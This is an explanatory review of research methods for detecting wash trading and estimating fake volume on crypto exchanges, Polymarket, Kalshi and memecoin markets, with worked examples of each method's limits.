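Cong, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Crypto Wash Trading*, applied three tests to 448 million trades in Bitcoin, ether, Litecoin and XRP on 29 crypto exchanges between July and November 2019. (*Management Science* published a later version in 2023.) Three of the exchanges held New York State's licence for crypto businesses, which has some of the strictest requirements in the world. The researchers split the other 26 into 10 with heavily visited websites and 16 with less traffic.

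The first test looks at leading digits. In many kinds of data, more numbers begin with 1 than with any other digit. Benford's law gives the share that begin with the digit d:

P(d) = log10(1 + 1/d)

Under Benford's law, 30.1% of amounts begin with 1, 17.6% with 2 and only 4.6% with 9. The law tends to hold for amounts that grow or shrink by percentages and range widely. If a trader's orders grow by a fixed percentage each time, from 1 token to 10, they take as long to go from 1 to 2 as from 4 to 8, so a large share of them begin with 1.

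Suppose 1,000 honest trades fit Benford's law exactly, so that 301 begin with 1 and 46 begin with 9. A forger then adds 900 trades, with sizes picked at random by a program between 1 and 10 tokens. Each digit comes first in about 100 of them. In the combined record, 401 of 1,900 trades begin with 1, which is 21% instead of 30%, and 146 begin with 9, which is 7.7% instead of 4.6%. Such gaps are usually judged with the chi-squared statistic, which is the squared difference between the actual and expected count for each digit, divided by the expected count and summed over all nine digits. Here it is about 170. If all the trades followed the law, it would exceed 15.5 by chance only one time in 20.

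If the forger had instead copied the sizes of 900 past genuine trades, the proportions would hardly have changed and the test would not have detected the fake ones.

Very large samples cause the opposite problem. On one of the licensed exchanges, 32.75% of Bitcoin trades began with 1. With a million trades, that small excess alone would add about 2,300 to the statistic, so a strict test would flag an exchange that Cong and colleagues consider clean. They presumably used percentages instead of raw counts.

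Their second test relies on people's preference for round numbers. On one licensed exchange, 16.4% of the Bitcoin trades between 0.015 and 0.025 coins were for exactly 0.02, while the most common unrounded size in that range accounted for 2.5%. A program that picks sizes at random leaves no such peaks. Half of the low-traffic exchanges had no peaks for any of the four coins.

The third test concerns the largest trades. In stock markets, the share of trades bigger than some size x falls roughly as a power of x:

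P(X > x) ∝ x^(−α)

Here α usually lies between 1 and 2, so doubling the trade size x leaves between a quarter and a half as many trades above it. The researchers fitted this curve to the largest 10% of trades on each exchange. A forger who caps order sizes to avoid attention cuts off this tail of large trades. On one low-traffic exchange, the number of trades dropped abruptly above a certain size.

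The licensed exchanges passed every test. Unlicensed exchanges with busy websites failed 21% of theirs on average, and those with less traffic failed 62%.

### How the estimate reaches 77.5%

A failed test suggests that something is odd about an exchange's trades, but not how much of its volume is fake. For that, Cong and colleagues returned to round numbers. They divided each exchange's weekly volume into trades of round sizes (for Bitcoin, multiples of 0.01 coins) and all other trades. On the licensed exchanges, they fitted the relationship between the two:

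ln(unrounded volume) = a + b · ln(round volume)

They then used each unlicensed exchange's round volume to predict its legitimate unrounded volume, and counted any unrounded volume above that prediction as wash trading.

In a simplified example with a fixed ratio instead of the fitted curve, the licensed exchanges have $70 of unrounded volume for every $30 of round volume. An unlicensed exchange reports $100 million of trading, $6 million of it in round sizes. At the same ratio, it should have $14 million of genuine unrounded trades, so the method counts $20 million as real and the other $80 million as wash trading.

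On the actual data, this method gave an estimated wash trading share that averaged just over 70% of volume per unlicensed exchange and 77.5% of their combined volume. Adjusting for exchange characteristics such as age, ranking and web traffic lowered the average to about 61%.

| | Licensed (3) | Unlicensed, busy website (10) | Unlicensed, less traffic (16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First digits break Benford's law for at least one coin | 0% | 20% | 50% |
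| No peaks at round sizes for any coin | 0% | 30% | 50% |
| Tail outside the usual range for all four coins | 0% | 20% | 63% |
| Estimated wash trading, from round sizes | under 5% | 53% | 82% |
| Estimated wash trading, from first digits | 3% | 13% | 19% |

The figure of under 5% comes from a check in which the researchers fitted the relationship on two licensed exchanges and applied it to the remaining one. The method found little wash trading there, so it doesn't flag every exchange. But the check covers only licensed exchanges, and the method's main assumption is that legitimate trading programs, which also use unrounded sizes, account for the same share of trading on all kinds of exchange. In the simplified example, if these programs traded twice as much on the unlicensed exchange for each dollar of round trades, the wash trading would be $66 million instead of $80 million. If they traded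 6.7 times as much, there would be none.

People can also produce unrounded trade sizes, because an order for "$100 of Bitcoin" buys an odd fraction of a coin. The researchers' results still held on the few exchanges where they had enough fee information to work out the dollar amounts.

Cong and colleagues give two main reasons to accept the assumption. The first is that trading programs behave much the same wherever they run, for which they cite a 2019 report by Alameda Research, a trading firm affiliated with the exchange FTX. The second, better reason comes from testing the unrounded trades alone against Benford's law and the power law. Trades by honest programs should still follow both laws, but many of the low-traffic exchanges failed the tests, which is hard to explain if the programs were honest.

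This defence is much weaker for the big exchanges. Trades on Binance, Huobi and OKEx followed Benford's law for every coin, and each exchange failed only one or two tests, yet the rounding method classifies more than half of their volume, on average, as wash trading. Their forgers may have chosen trade sizes more carefully, or these exchanges may have attracted an unusual number of professional traders who use their own programs.

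The last row of the table comes from applying a different method to the same trades. The researchers assumed that all trades whose size began with 1 were genuine, used Benford's law to infer the total volume, and compared this with the reported total. They repeated the calculation for each digit and took the median difference, which was 16.3% for the unlicensed exchanges. They regard this as a lower bound because the method misses fake trades whose first digits follow Benford's law. They concede that the rounding estimate would be more of an upper bound if legitimate trading programs inflated it.

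An agent correcting an unlicensed exchange's volume would therefore count either 22 or 84 cents of each reported dollar as real, depending on the method. Both figures are for 2019.

### Competition between exchanges

The exchanges with the most to gain from fake volume had the most of it, which is some of the best evidence that much of this volume was fake. CoinMarketCap, the leading comparison website, ranked exchanges almost entirely by reported volume at the time. An exchange with 70% fake volume could climb 46 places according to the paper's introduction, but "more than 25" according to a later passage. Wash trading made up an estimated 48% of volume on exchanges over five years old, compared with 83% on newer ones, which had fewer customers and less of a reputation to lose.

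Faking volume also seems to have attracted genuine trading. When an exchange reported more volume in one week, its estimated genuine volume tended to be higher the next. In weeks with more estimated wash trading, prices on unlicensed exchanges rose relative to those on licensed ones, then fell back the week after. An agent that bought on an unlicensed exchange while prices were raised would on average have overpaid slightly.

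Amiram, Lyandres and Rabetti built on this work in *Trading Volume Manipulation and Competition Among Centralized Crypto Exchanges* (2025), using additional detection tools and more recent data. They found a link between competition and wash trading, which makes sense if customers choose exchanges from a ranking by volume. An honest exchange drops in the ranking when its rivals inflate their volume, so it faces pressure to do the same. More competition may therefore make the information customers rely on less accurate.

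However, errors in the underlying estimates could produce such correlations. Professional traders profit from price differences between exchanges, so they may be most active where several exchanges compete. A method that misclassifies their programs as wash traders would then give higher estimates of wash trading in competitive markets, even if there was none.

It is also hard to tell whether exchanges or their customers fake the trades. If customers did, there should be less wash trading where fees are high, but Cong and colleagues found no systematic relationship with fees. This points towards the exchanges. At least one exchange, Coinsquare in Canada, did fake trades itself. In a 2020 settlement with the Ontario Securities Commission, it admitted to about 840,000 wash trades involving some 590,000 bitcoins. The commission had alleged that the chief executive told his staff to make them.

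Several ranking websites stopped relying on volume alone after the study first circulated in late 2019.

### Bursts of trading

Two newer methods look mainly at when trades happen. The one by Fabre and Muni Toke starts from a Hawkes process, a model in which each trade makes further trades more likely for a while. The expected rate of trading at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ α·e^(−β(t − t_k))

where μ is the background rate and the sum runs over all earlier trades, at times t_k. Each of them raises the rate by α, and the effect fades at speed β. This describes ordinary markets fairly well, since trades tend to provoke other trades. In the new version, μ, α and β can switch between hidden states. The model has to work out from the trades alone when the market is calm, when it is busy, and when it is in an extreme burst.

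The researchers applied it to SEI, a token launched in 2023, using trades on Coinbase between 5:00 and 12:00 UTC from December 2023 to March 2024. They kept only trades that left the price unchanged, because a wash trader who repeatedly fills his own standing order trades at one price. They fitted the model on one day and tested it on the same weekday a week later.

The market spent 0.14% of its time in the burst state, or about 35 seconds of each seven-hour session. The bursts accounted for 24% of the buying volume and 21% of the selling volume, $216 million in total. In a typical burst, tens or hundreds of orders hit the same price within milliseconds.

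That is unusual, but it may not be wash trading. Sell orders normally arrive when few buyers are waiting. Before these bursts of selling, however, buyers had placed orders for an unusually large number of tokens at the best buying price. Fabre and Muni Toke consider this atypical and possibly manipulative. But an honest trader with a lot to sell would also wait for a large buyer and then sell as fast as possible. The price often moved after a burst, which fits this explanation too. The researchers had no record of which trades were fake, and they warn that the method will produce false positives.

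Coinbase also holds the New York licence that Cong and colleagues used to define their clean exchanges. If most of the bursts were wash trading, a licence is a poor guarantee of clean trading, at least for small tokens. It was never a complete guarantee, since Coinbase had already paid a fine over wash trading that took place several years before its 2021 stock market listing.

### Trades that stop matching the volume

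*Detecting Unusual Trading Patterns on Cryptocurrency Exchanges by Means of Complexity Measures* (Zwydak, Wątorek et al., July 2026) examines trading in Bitcoin, ether and XRP on Binance, Bitget, KuCoin and Kraken from April to June 2025. It uses the number of trades, the total volume and the price change in every minute. In a normal market these three series rise and fall together. The paper measures how closely they do so after removing slower trends from each series, and repeats the calculation every day using the previous seven days of data.

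They also calculated approximate entropy, which measures how unpredictable a series is. The less often similar short sequences, such as "40 trades, then 45", are followed by similar numbers, the higher the entropy.

On Bitget, trading in Bitcoin and ether changed abruptly on 21 May 2025:

- Bitcoin trades had appeared in an average of 12 seconds of each minute. Afterwards they appeared in 55.5.
- The average trade shrank from 0.0078 to 0.0024 bitcoin, and from 0.66 to 0.027 ether.
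- The link between the number of trades and the volume nearly vanished.
- The number of trades on Bitget had moved partly in step with the other exchanges, with correlations of about 0.4 to 0.6. These fell to about zero.
- The entropy of the number of trades rose sharply.

When the researchers removed trades below 0.001 bitcoin, worth about $100, they found quiet minutes that a constant stream of tiny trades had filled.

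Nothing similar happened to XRP on Bitget, so an exchange-wide change in trade reporting is an unlikely explanation. Prices on Bitget continued to follow those elsewhere, so a detector that looked only at prices would have missed the change.

Zwydak and colleagues don't claim to have found wash trading. New trading programs, or a market maker that split its orders into smaller pieces, could produce the same pattern. Whatever the cause, an agent that counts trades would have seen a sudden surge of interest in Bitcoin on Bitget, while one that reads volume would have seen a much smaller change. The clearest evidence came from comparing Bitget with its own past. If an exchange had produced this stream of tiny trades from its first day, that comparison would have shown no change, although the exchange might still have looked odd beside its competitors.

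### Checks against known wash trades

To measure how well statistical tests detect wash trading, researchers need records that show who made each trade. Aloosh and Li used account records leaked from Mt. Gox, a Bitcoin exchange that collapsed in 2014. Their paper, *Direct Evidence of Bitcoin Wash Trading* (2024), shows individual traders filling their own orders.

Cong and colleagues say that this verifies their detection methods, though they are not neutral judges of their own work. The evidence proves that wash trading took place, but it gives less support to the 77.5% estimate, which concerns other exchanges several years later, where the exchanges themselves may have done much of the faking. In a 2019 version of their paper, Aloosh and Li argued that wash trading on Mt. Gox was limited. Account records can also miss wash trades by someone who used two accounts in different names.

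Falk, Tsoukalas and Zhang made a similar comparison using digital collectibles in *Crypto Wash Trading: Direct vs. Indirect Estimation* (2023). Collectibles trade on public blockchains, so the researchers could identify suspicious trades from the wallets involved and check statistical methods against them. According to Fabre and Muni Toke, the comparison showed that such methods "can fail substantially". This may be partly because collectibles are hard to test this way. Buyers usually take one item at a time, so the tests have to use prices instead of quantities, and sellers have their own reasons for choosing particular prices.

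These tests are still useful as a warning. An exchange that fails most of them, as many low-traffic exchanges did in 2019, deserves suspicion, and an agent could reasonably avoid it. Their estimates of the percentage of volume that is wash trading are much less reliable. No published check shows that subtracting these estimates from reported volume gives roughly the real figure.

Passing these tests is weaker evidence of real trading than failing them is of wash trading, because anyone can read how the tests work. A forger can copy real trade sizes, round some of them, add a few large trades and spread the rest over the day. This would probably slow him down, but it wouldn't raise his fees.

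An agent could easily run the digit test itself on a token's trades. With the mixture of honest and fake trades in the earlier example, about 170 trades would give it an 80% chance of detecting a problem. But small honest markets may also fail the test. If a token's only market maker always offers 50 tokens at a time, many trades will be for exactly 50, so far too many trade sizes will begin with 5.

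### Near-identical trades on Kalshi

In September 2026 a former quantitative trader accused Kalshi of inflating the trading volume of its ether perpetual, a futures contract with no expiry date, according to Pluang's *Kalshi faces allegations of inflated crypto per...* (2026). Kalshi is a US-regulated exchange best known for its prediction markets. The trader pointed to repeated trade sizes and extremely high turnover.

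The size pattern was easy to confirm from Kalshi's public data feed. The Defiant's *One Size Dominates Kalshi's ETH Perp Volume* (2026) analysed 120,000 trades and found that nearly half of them, with 63% of the dollar value, were the same size. According to *Trump Jr.'s Betting Pals Embroiled in $5BN Trading Feud* (Latchem, 2026), the Wall Street Journal then found almost a million near-identical trades of around $5,500 over a few weeks. They were worth more than $5 billion and made up over a third of all trades in the contract. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates Kalshi, was examining the trades at the time to decide whether to open an enforcement investigation.

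*The Facts Behind Kalshi's Perpetuals Volume* (Kalshi, 2026) denies any wash trading. Kalshi pays market makers a flat fee to keep orders standing in the market. In the paper's hypothetical example, a firm receives $100,000 a month if it offers both to buy and to sell at least $5,000 of a contract, at prices no more than 0.1% apart, for 95% of every hour. The firm has to keep its offers open even when it would prefer not to trade. If its prices briefly lag behind the rest of the market, faster traders can buy from it too cheaply or sell to it at too high a price.

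Such a scheme could easily produce identical trades, because the market maker's program offers the same amount each time, a faster trader takes all of it, and the program replaces the offer. Kalshi says hundreds of separate traders did this to one market maker, which consistently lost money.

Kalshi also argues that these payments give nobody a reason to wash trade, because they reward standing orders rather than volume. That seems right on the terms it describes, but another of its programmes makes wash trading cheaper. Since July, Kalshi has refunded all perpetuals trading fees to members that settle their own trades without a broker. Srinivasan (2026), in *Kalshi to offer incentive to deepen perpetual futures liquidity*, reported plans for a further incentive for such members in August. The refund can't exceed the fees, so a wash trade earns nothing from it. But a member that wanted higher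 volume for another reason could have produced it very cheaply.

The market maker's losses are also weaker evidence than they look. If it lost 0.01% on each trade, it would lose 55 cents on a $5,500 trade and $500,000 on $5 billion of trades. But if the traders on the other side secretly had the same owner as the market maker, the owner would have lost nothing, as in one of the Polymarket schemes.

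Kalshi says that it blocks traders from trading with themselves and watches for partners who trade with each other. Outsiders can check part of its explanation by comparing each trade with the price of ether on larger exchanges a second later. If the faster traders nearly always bought just before the price rose and sold just before it fell, they were probably exploiting slow offers, as Kalshi's explanation suggests. But colluding accounts could produce the same pattern by trading with each other at outdated prices, though strangers might take those offers first. The most important point in Kalshi's defence is that hundreds of distinct traders were on the other side of the trades. The public data can't confirm this because it doesn't include accounts, but the CFTC can ask for the account records.

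Even if Kalshi is entirely right, its volume could still mislead an agent. Trades worth $5 billion over a few weeks average well over $100 million a day, so an agent that limited each order to 1% of daily volume could place an order for more than $1 million. But the offer that produced most of that volume was for only about $5,500 at a time.

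## Detecting wash trading from account records

With blockchain data, or the account records that occasionally leak from an exchange, researchers can look for individual fake trades instead of using trade sizes to estimate what percentage of trading is fake. Because they don't know who owns each wallet, they mostly search for groups of wallets that trade as if one person owned them all.

### Closed cycles

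Suppose wallet A sells 100 tokens to B, B sells them to C, and C sells them back to A. The market has gained 300 tokens of volume, but each wallet holds what it held before. *Detecting wash trade in financial market using digraphs and dynamic programming* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that searches for such cycles among orders that haven't yet executed, so that an exchange could block them. The program finds sets of orders with matching volumes, then checks whether executing them would leave every trader's position unchanged. Cao and colleagues tested it on real orders for seven stocks, after planting artificial wash trades among them. The program could find the planted patterns, but the test didn't measure how often real wash traders use them.

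Victor and Weintraud (2021), in *Detecting and quantifying wash trading on decentralized cryptocurrency exchanges*, adapted the idea to completed trades on two exchanges, IDEX and EtherDelta. They first looked for groups of wallets in which tokens could move from any wallet to any other through a chain of trades, and kept the groups that recurred unusually often. Within each group, they then searched a fixed period for sets of trades that left every wallet's position almost unchanged.

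An outside trader can break such a cycle by accident. If he buys the tokens that B meant to sell to C, then C has nothing to sell back to A. The trade between A and B was still fake, but a search for cycles will miss it. Such a search also misses open chains, like the one in which 16 Polymarket wallets passed along 95 shares, because they don't form a cycle.

Sirolly and colleagues ran Victor and Weintraud's cycle method on Polymarket. They dropped the requirement that a group recur, because many colluding wallets complete a cycle together only once. The cycle method found 26.5% of the volume that their own method flagged, while their method found 80.5% of the volume that the cycle method flagged. Given their overall estimate that 24% of Polymarket's volume was wash trading, these figures imply that the cycle method flagged about 8% of the volume, and that using both methods would raise the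 total only to about 26%. In the largest cluster, which had over 109,000 wallets, the cycle method flagged almost none of the trading and their method flagged 93%.

The same weakness may affect the evidence from Mt. Gox. In the leaked records, Aloosh and Li found that trades with the same account on both sides made up 1.4% of volume, and that cycles between different accounts added very little. Wash traders there may have rarely used a second account, or they may have traded in patterns that a search for cycles misses.

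### Scoring wallets by their trading partners

Sirolly, Ma, Kanoria and Sethi developed a method that can detect wash trading even when the trades don't form a cycle. It relies on two habits of wash traders: they close their positions so that they can reuse the money, and they trade mostly with each other. Honest market makers also close their positions, but they trade with many different traders.

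Each wallet's initial score is the fraction of its trading volume that took place in markets where it closed its position at least once. A wallet that traded 80,000 shares in such markets and 20,000 in markets where it held its shares to the end starts at 0.8. A position counts as closed once it falls at least 99.5% below its peak, so a wash trader can't avoid a high score by keeping a few shares. Adding a few small honest bets barely lowers the score, because it depends on volume.

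The method then repeatedly adjusts each wallet's score towards those of its trading partners, until the scores satisfy

x = ½(x0 + Bx)

x0 holds the initial scores, x holds the final scores, and B holds the share of each wallet's volume that it traded with each other wallet. A wallet's final score is the average of its own initial score and the volume-weighted average of its partners' final scores. Each round of adjustment at least halves the largest remaining error, so the scores converge quickly, taking 12 rounds on Polymarket.

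Consider four wallets. Two colluders always close their positions and trade only with each other. A market maker also always closes, but trades only with a holder who never does. (A real market maker would need at least two holders, one to buy from and one to sell to, but the scores would be the same.)

| Wallet | Initial score | After 1 round | After 2 | After 3 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
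| Each colluder | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Market maker | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 2/3 |
| Holder | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 1/3 |

The holder's final score is half the market maker's, h = ½m, and the market maker's is m = ½(1 + h), so m = 2/3 and h = 1/3. A threshold of 0.9 flags only the colluders' trades with each other, even though the market maker closed its positions just as reliably as the colluders did.

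The example also shows how a colluder could lower his score. Suppose the two colluders do a share p of their trading with outsiders whose scores average 1/3. Each colluder then scores

(1 + p/3) / (1 + p)

They score 0.94 when 10% of their trading is outside the pair, and fall below 0.9 once that share passes about 18%. They can therefore evade detection, but they risk losing money on every trade with a stranger because those trades are real.

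The method works on Polymarket partly because many people there buy shares and hold them until the event is decided. If all honest traders closed their positions before then, every wallet's score would start at 1 and stay there, and the method would flag the entire market. Sirolly and colleagues propose trying it on other kinds of markets, but it may do badly where most of the volume comes from day traders or fast trading firms that trade mostly with each other.

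### A threshold for each market

The method flags a trade only if both wallets score above a threshold, which the researchers choose separately for each market. For each candidate threshold, they list the suspects, which are the wallets that would have at least one flagged trade in that market. They then calculate the spillover, which is the share of the suspects' trading that was with non-suspects. If the suspects took part in trades totaling 1 million shares, and 980,000 of those shares were traded between suspects, the spillover is 2%.

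They pick the threshold between 0.8 and 0.99 with the lowest spillover. They treat all spillovers under 0.1% as equal and choose the lowest threshold in a tie. If the spillover exceeds 10% at every threshold, they flag nothing in that market. The lower limit of 0.8 is necessary because a very low threshold, such as 0.3 in the four-wallet example, makes everyone a suspect, which also produces no spillover.

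In the market where MAY175 and MAY176 sold the same shares back and forth 90 times, this procedure set the threshold at about 0.915. That threshold flagged 57% of the shares traded there, with a spillover of about 2%. A threshold of 0.998 would have caught MAY175 but not its main partner, and would have raised the spillover to 98%.

A wallet's score is based on its trading in all markets, which should prevent some false alarms. Two strangers might easily open and close positions against each other in a quiet market, but they are unlikely to do so in every market they enter.

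### How much of Polymarket's volume was fake

From November 2022 to 12 October 2025, people traded 29 billion shares on Polymarket, and the method flagged 24.2% of them. It flagged more than half of the trading in 14% of wallets. The percentage flagged each week was close to zero until mid-2024, peaked near 60% in December 2024, and stayed below 5% for most of the summer of 2025. It rose again to about 20% in early October.

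The share also varied by subject:

| Category | Flagged share of all volume | Highest week |
|---|---|---|
| Sports | 45% | 90% (October 2024) |
| Elections | 17% | 95% (March 2025) |
| Politics | 12% | 60% (December 2024) |
| Crypto | 3% | 21% (October 2025) |

Wash trading's share of election betting may have peaked in March 2025 partly because few people were betting on elections by then, so the same amount of wash trading would have made up more of the total.

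Individual markets differed even more. Fewer than 10% of markets had any flagged trades, and in most of the 50 largest, either very little or almost all of the trading was wash trading. The fifth-largest market in Polymarket's history was on whether Nicolae Ciucă would win the 2024 Romanian presidential election. Its volume was 326.5 million shares, worth only $2.6 million, and the method flagged 98.5% of them.

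An agent would therefore gain little by subtracting 24% from every volume figure. In the Ciucă market, it would still count about 248 million shares as real, when the method suggests that only about 5 million were. In the many markets with no flagged trades, it would discard about a quarter of the volume for no reason.

A result of zero can also mean that the method failed to separate wash traders from other traders. The method flagged nothing in the three largest markets, all connected with the 2024 US presidential election, because no threshold there kept the spillover below 10%. Chaos Labs, a crypto research firm, had estimated that about a third of trading in the presidential market was wash trading. An agent should treat wash trading in these markets as unmeasured rather than absent.

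### How far to trust the estimate

With a single threshold for all of Polymarket, the flagged share rises from 18.0% at a threshold of 0.99 to 24.2% at 0.939 and 29.2% at 0.9. In the market-by-market version, the lower limit of 0.8 and the maximum spillover of 10% both moderately affect the result. Sirolly and colleagues chose these two settings partly by looking at diagrams of who traded with whom in large markets and checking that the method caught the obviously strange clusters.

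Nobody has a list of Polymarket trades known to be fake, so the method's mistakes can't be counted directly. The best of the researchers' several indirect checks uses payments between wallets. They traced 1,028 wallets back to one called fengchu, which had sent about $5,000 to each of six others in October 2024. The group traded $407 million of shares, mostly on sports, and lost $511 in total. The method flagged 99.9% of the trading within the group. The scoring did not use the payments, so this is good evidence that the method catches large, closed groups.

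It is weaker evidence about wash trading in general, because the researchers found their clusters by looking for wallets with similar names, similar statistics or the same few trading partners, which are probably easier to catch than most. The method flagged only 56% of the internal trading in another group linked by payments, which had 1,823 trading wallets.

Even with a threshold as low as 0.8, the method flags almost no wash trading before June 2024. This is some evidence that false alarms are uncommon, because a method that often flagged honest traders should have flagged them in those months too. However, honest trading programs, which close positions quickly, may also have become more common after that date, so some later detections could be false alarms.

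High-scoring wallets also behaved suspiciously in ways that the method doesn't measure. Among wallets that had closed at least one position, 44% of the high scorers typically closed positions within a minute of opening them, compared with 6% of the low scorers. The high scorers' prices barely moved between opening and closing. An honest market maker could show the same pattern, so this mainly confirms that the high scorers were fast traders.

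A Polymarket representative had no immediate comment and said the company was reviewing the study, according to Beyoud (2025), in *Polymarket volume inflated by ‘artificial’ activity, study finds*. The researchers don't accuse Polymarket of doing the wash trading. Sirolly told Beyoud that real trading peaked with news about the events people were betting on, while peaks in wash trading were more likely to follow rumours about a Polymarket token. This fits the theory that users were wash trading in the hope of an airdrop.

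### Patterns that escape the scores

Sirolly and colleagues also wrote a separate search for each of four simple patterns, and checked how much of the volume it found their main method had flagged:

- 95% for clusters, in which wallets trade with several partners each
- 85% for chains
- 64% for pairs that open and close positions against each other within three minutes
- 12% for triangles

Most of the triangles came from one group of 890 wallets. The group sometimes failed to complete a triangle, which left wallets holding shares until the market was decided. Wallets that trade only with each other and close positions in 85% of their trading all score 0.85, and many of this group's wallets scored between 0.8 and 0.9. The main method flagged 8.7% of the group's internal trading, while the older cycle search flagged 72.2%. The cycle search is therefore still worth running, even though it finds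 much less overall.

A wallet called monasa used a different arrangement. It bought about 15,000 shares, sold 12,000 of them to three other wallets, and bought them back a few seconds later. It repeated this 280 times, each time with three new wallets, and always kept at least 3,000 shares. Its 1,811 partners had all joined Polymarket within the same 18 minutes. The main method flagged none of the trading among these wallets, which Sirolly and colleagues mention as a limitation.

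Wash traders could avoid detection by keeping a reserve. If a central wallet holds its reserve until the market is decided, it never closes its position, while its partners always close theirs. The central wallet then scores about 1/3 and the partners about 2/3, the same as the honest holder and market maker in the earlier example. The researchers suggest changing the initial score to catch such schemes, for example by comparing when trading partners created their wallets.

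Wash traders could also avoid selling. One wallet buys "Yes" shares, another buys the matching "No" shares, and the second transfers its shares to the first. Polymarket lets anyone exchange a "Yes" share and a matching "No" share for a dollar, so the owner of both wallets gets his money back without a sale. Both wallets have only bought, so they start with a score of zero. However, the transfer is public, so anyone who looked could link the two wallets.

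In other cases, fake traders trade with strangers. In one market, 3,866 wallets bought shares at 99.6 cents and sold them at 99.5 cents, with 12 apparently honest market makers on the other side. These wallets accounted for 4.6% of the volume. The method generally doesn't flag this kind of trading. It may not count as wash trading, since the market makers were independent, but it is no better a guide than wash trading to what anyone expects to happen.

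Sirolly and colleagues calculated their scores from almost three years of trading, but an agent that reads a volume figure today can use only the trades made so far. New wallets have short histories, and a forger can create thousands of them in minutes.

### Other counts from 2026

Three later papers screened Polymarket trades for wash trading before studying something else. Their results look very different:

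| Study | What it counted as suspicious | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sirolly and colleagues | Trades between high-scoring wallets | 24.2% of shares |
| *Whether Is Not When* | The same, plus self-trades | 13.8% of shares |
| *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* | Purchases by wallets that trade with very few others | 3.9% of money spent |
| *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* | Self-trades and quickly reversed trades | 0.97% in the median market |

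*Whether Is Not When* (2026) applied Sirolly and colleagues' method and settings only to sets of markets on whether something will happen by different dates. It also calculated the scores from those markets alone, ignoring wallets' behaviour elsewhere. The lower figure may reflect the choice of markets and doesn't show that wash trading declined.

*The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how concentrated each wallet's trading was by squaring each trading partner's share of the wallet's volume and adding up the squares. The result is 1 for a single partner, 0.5 for two equal partners and 0.1 for ten. The paper excluded purchases by wallets that scored 0.5 or above. Those wallets were 17.7% of the total but accounted for only 3.9% of the money spent, probably because the rule catches many people who made one or two small bets. The rule also misses wash traders who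 spread their trading over a large cluster of wallets.

*The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) used the narrowest rule. It flagged a trade if the same wallet was on both sides, or if two wallets swapped roles within 128 blocks (four to five minutes). Across 600 markets, the highest flagged share was 22.2%. The paper calls its figures a lower bound because they leave out longer chains and clusters.

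Its median of 0.97% is compatible with the 24.2% estimate, because a median describes a typical market and wash trading is concentrated in a few large ones. Under Sirolly and colleagues' method, the median market has no wash trading.

Trading volume can also be useless as a signal without any wash trading. In October 2026 Wired reported that over $600 million of trading in Polymarket's election markets happened after the races had ended, as quoted in Slashdot's *Over $600 Million In Polymarket Election Trades Took Place After Races Ended* (2026). Some traders may have had honest reasons, such as selling a winning share early instead of waiting for the payout. But an agent that took this volume as a sign of a well-informed forecast would be wrong, because the result was already known.

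### Three rules for memecoins

Scoring wallets by their trading partners doesn't work directly on an automated market maker, because every wallet trades with the pool. Only a wash trader's own purchases and sales can distinguish him from other customers there.

Mongardini and Mei looked for such signs in the 707 memecoins that had more than doubled in price. They first used daily price and volume data to pick out days when volume rose by more than 500% from the day before while the price moved by less than 5%. This gave 3,264 suspicious days in 377 tokens. They then applied three rules to the trades on those days.

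| Rule | Days flagged | Flagged by this rule only |
|---|---|---|
| A wallet bought and sold almost equal amounts (within 2%) on the same day | 958 | 765 |
| Wallets that both bought and sold produced at least 99% of the volume | 219 | 41 |
| The same wallets took part on every day of suspected wash trading in the token | 37 | 14 |

Together the rules flagged 1,014 days in 282 tokens, but all three flagged only seven of those days (0.69%). Some disagreement is natural because the rules measure different things. But an agent that required all three to agree would miss nearly all of the flagged days, and one that accepted a flag from any one rule would in practice rely on the rule about equal purchases and sales.

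That rule is fairly weak on its own. A single wallet can cause a day to be flagged, even if many other people traded that day, and that wallet may belong to an honest day trader, who often ends the day with what he had in the morning. One actor accounted for about half of the flagged days. The count is therefore best read as the number of days on which someone probably faked some volume, and it doesn't measure the share of volume that was fake.

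The rules flagged only 31% of the suspicious days. Trading on the other days may have been genuine, or the wash traders may have split their purchases and sales between wallets. An agent that sees only a price and volume chart can't tell which.

The creator in the $5,000 case bought from the pool and sold back to it in equal amounts, so he would have been easy to catch if he had used one wallet. But if he had faked $1.5 million in volume every day from the launch, volume would never have jumped, so Mongardini and Mei's first filter would not have flagged him. He could also have bought with some wallets, sold with others, and moved the tokens between them privately.

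Most of the detected wash trading was tiny. The median flagged day had $830 of volume, far too little to pass a $1 million volume filter. However, that was an increase of 1,759% over the day before, so it would have triggered an agent told to buy when volume doubles. A token's age offers little protection, because the median token had existed for 85 days before its first flagged day.

### Fake volume as a warning

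If creators fake volume to attract buyers before they cash out, an agent might be able to use wash trading as a warning that a token is about to collapse. *From Hype to Collapse* (2026), a study of rug pulls on the Solana blockchain, describes wash trading as part of the preparation for a rug pull. Solana's network fees average $0.00025 per transaction, so 10,000 wash trades cost $2.50 plus the pool's fees.

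Mongardini and Mei's data allow a rough test. They found wash trading or price inflation in 311 of the 707 successful coins. Of those, 39 (13%) later went through a rug pull or a pump and dump, in which insiders drive up the price and then sell, compared with 23 (6%) of the other 396 coins.

The difference was similar among 124 memecoins that two major data sites had removed from their listings. About 31% of those with wash trading or price inflation had gone through one of these schemes, compared with about 10% of the rest.

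Earlier faking roughly doubled or tripled the risk in these samples. Part of this increase may come from how the researchers defined the schemes. Their pump-and-dump test and their first filter for wash trading both require volume to rise by more than 500%, so a coin with erratic volume is more likely to be flagged by both. Even among the successful coins with fake volume, most didn't collapse in a way that the tests could detect during the study.

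In *Early Rug Pull Warning for BSC Meme Tokens*, Cao, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to give such warnings on BNB Smart Chain, a blockchain with low fees. They derived 12 measurements for each token from three patterns of wash trading: self-trading, repeated trades between the same pair of wallets, and cycles. The measurements include how often the same two wallets traded with each other, how much of the activity involved the ten busiest wallets, and how bursty the trading was.

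The best model's warnings were right 93% of the time, and it caught 62% of the high-risk cases. The median warning came about an hour before the collapse and the average was 3.8 hours before, so an agent that checks its holdings once a day would often have seen the warning too late.

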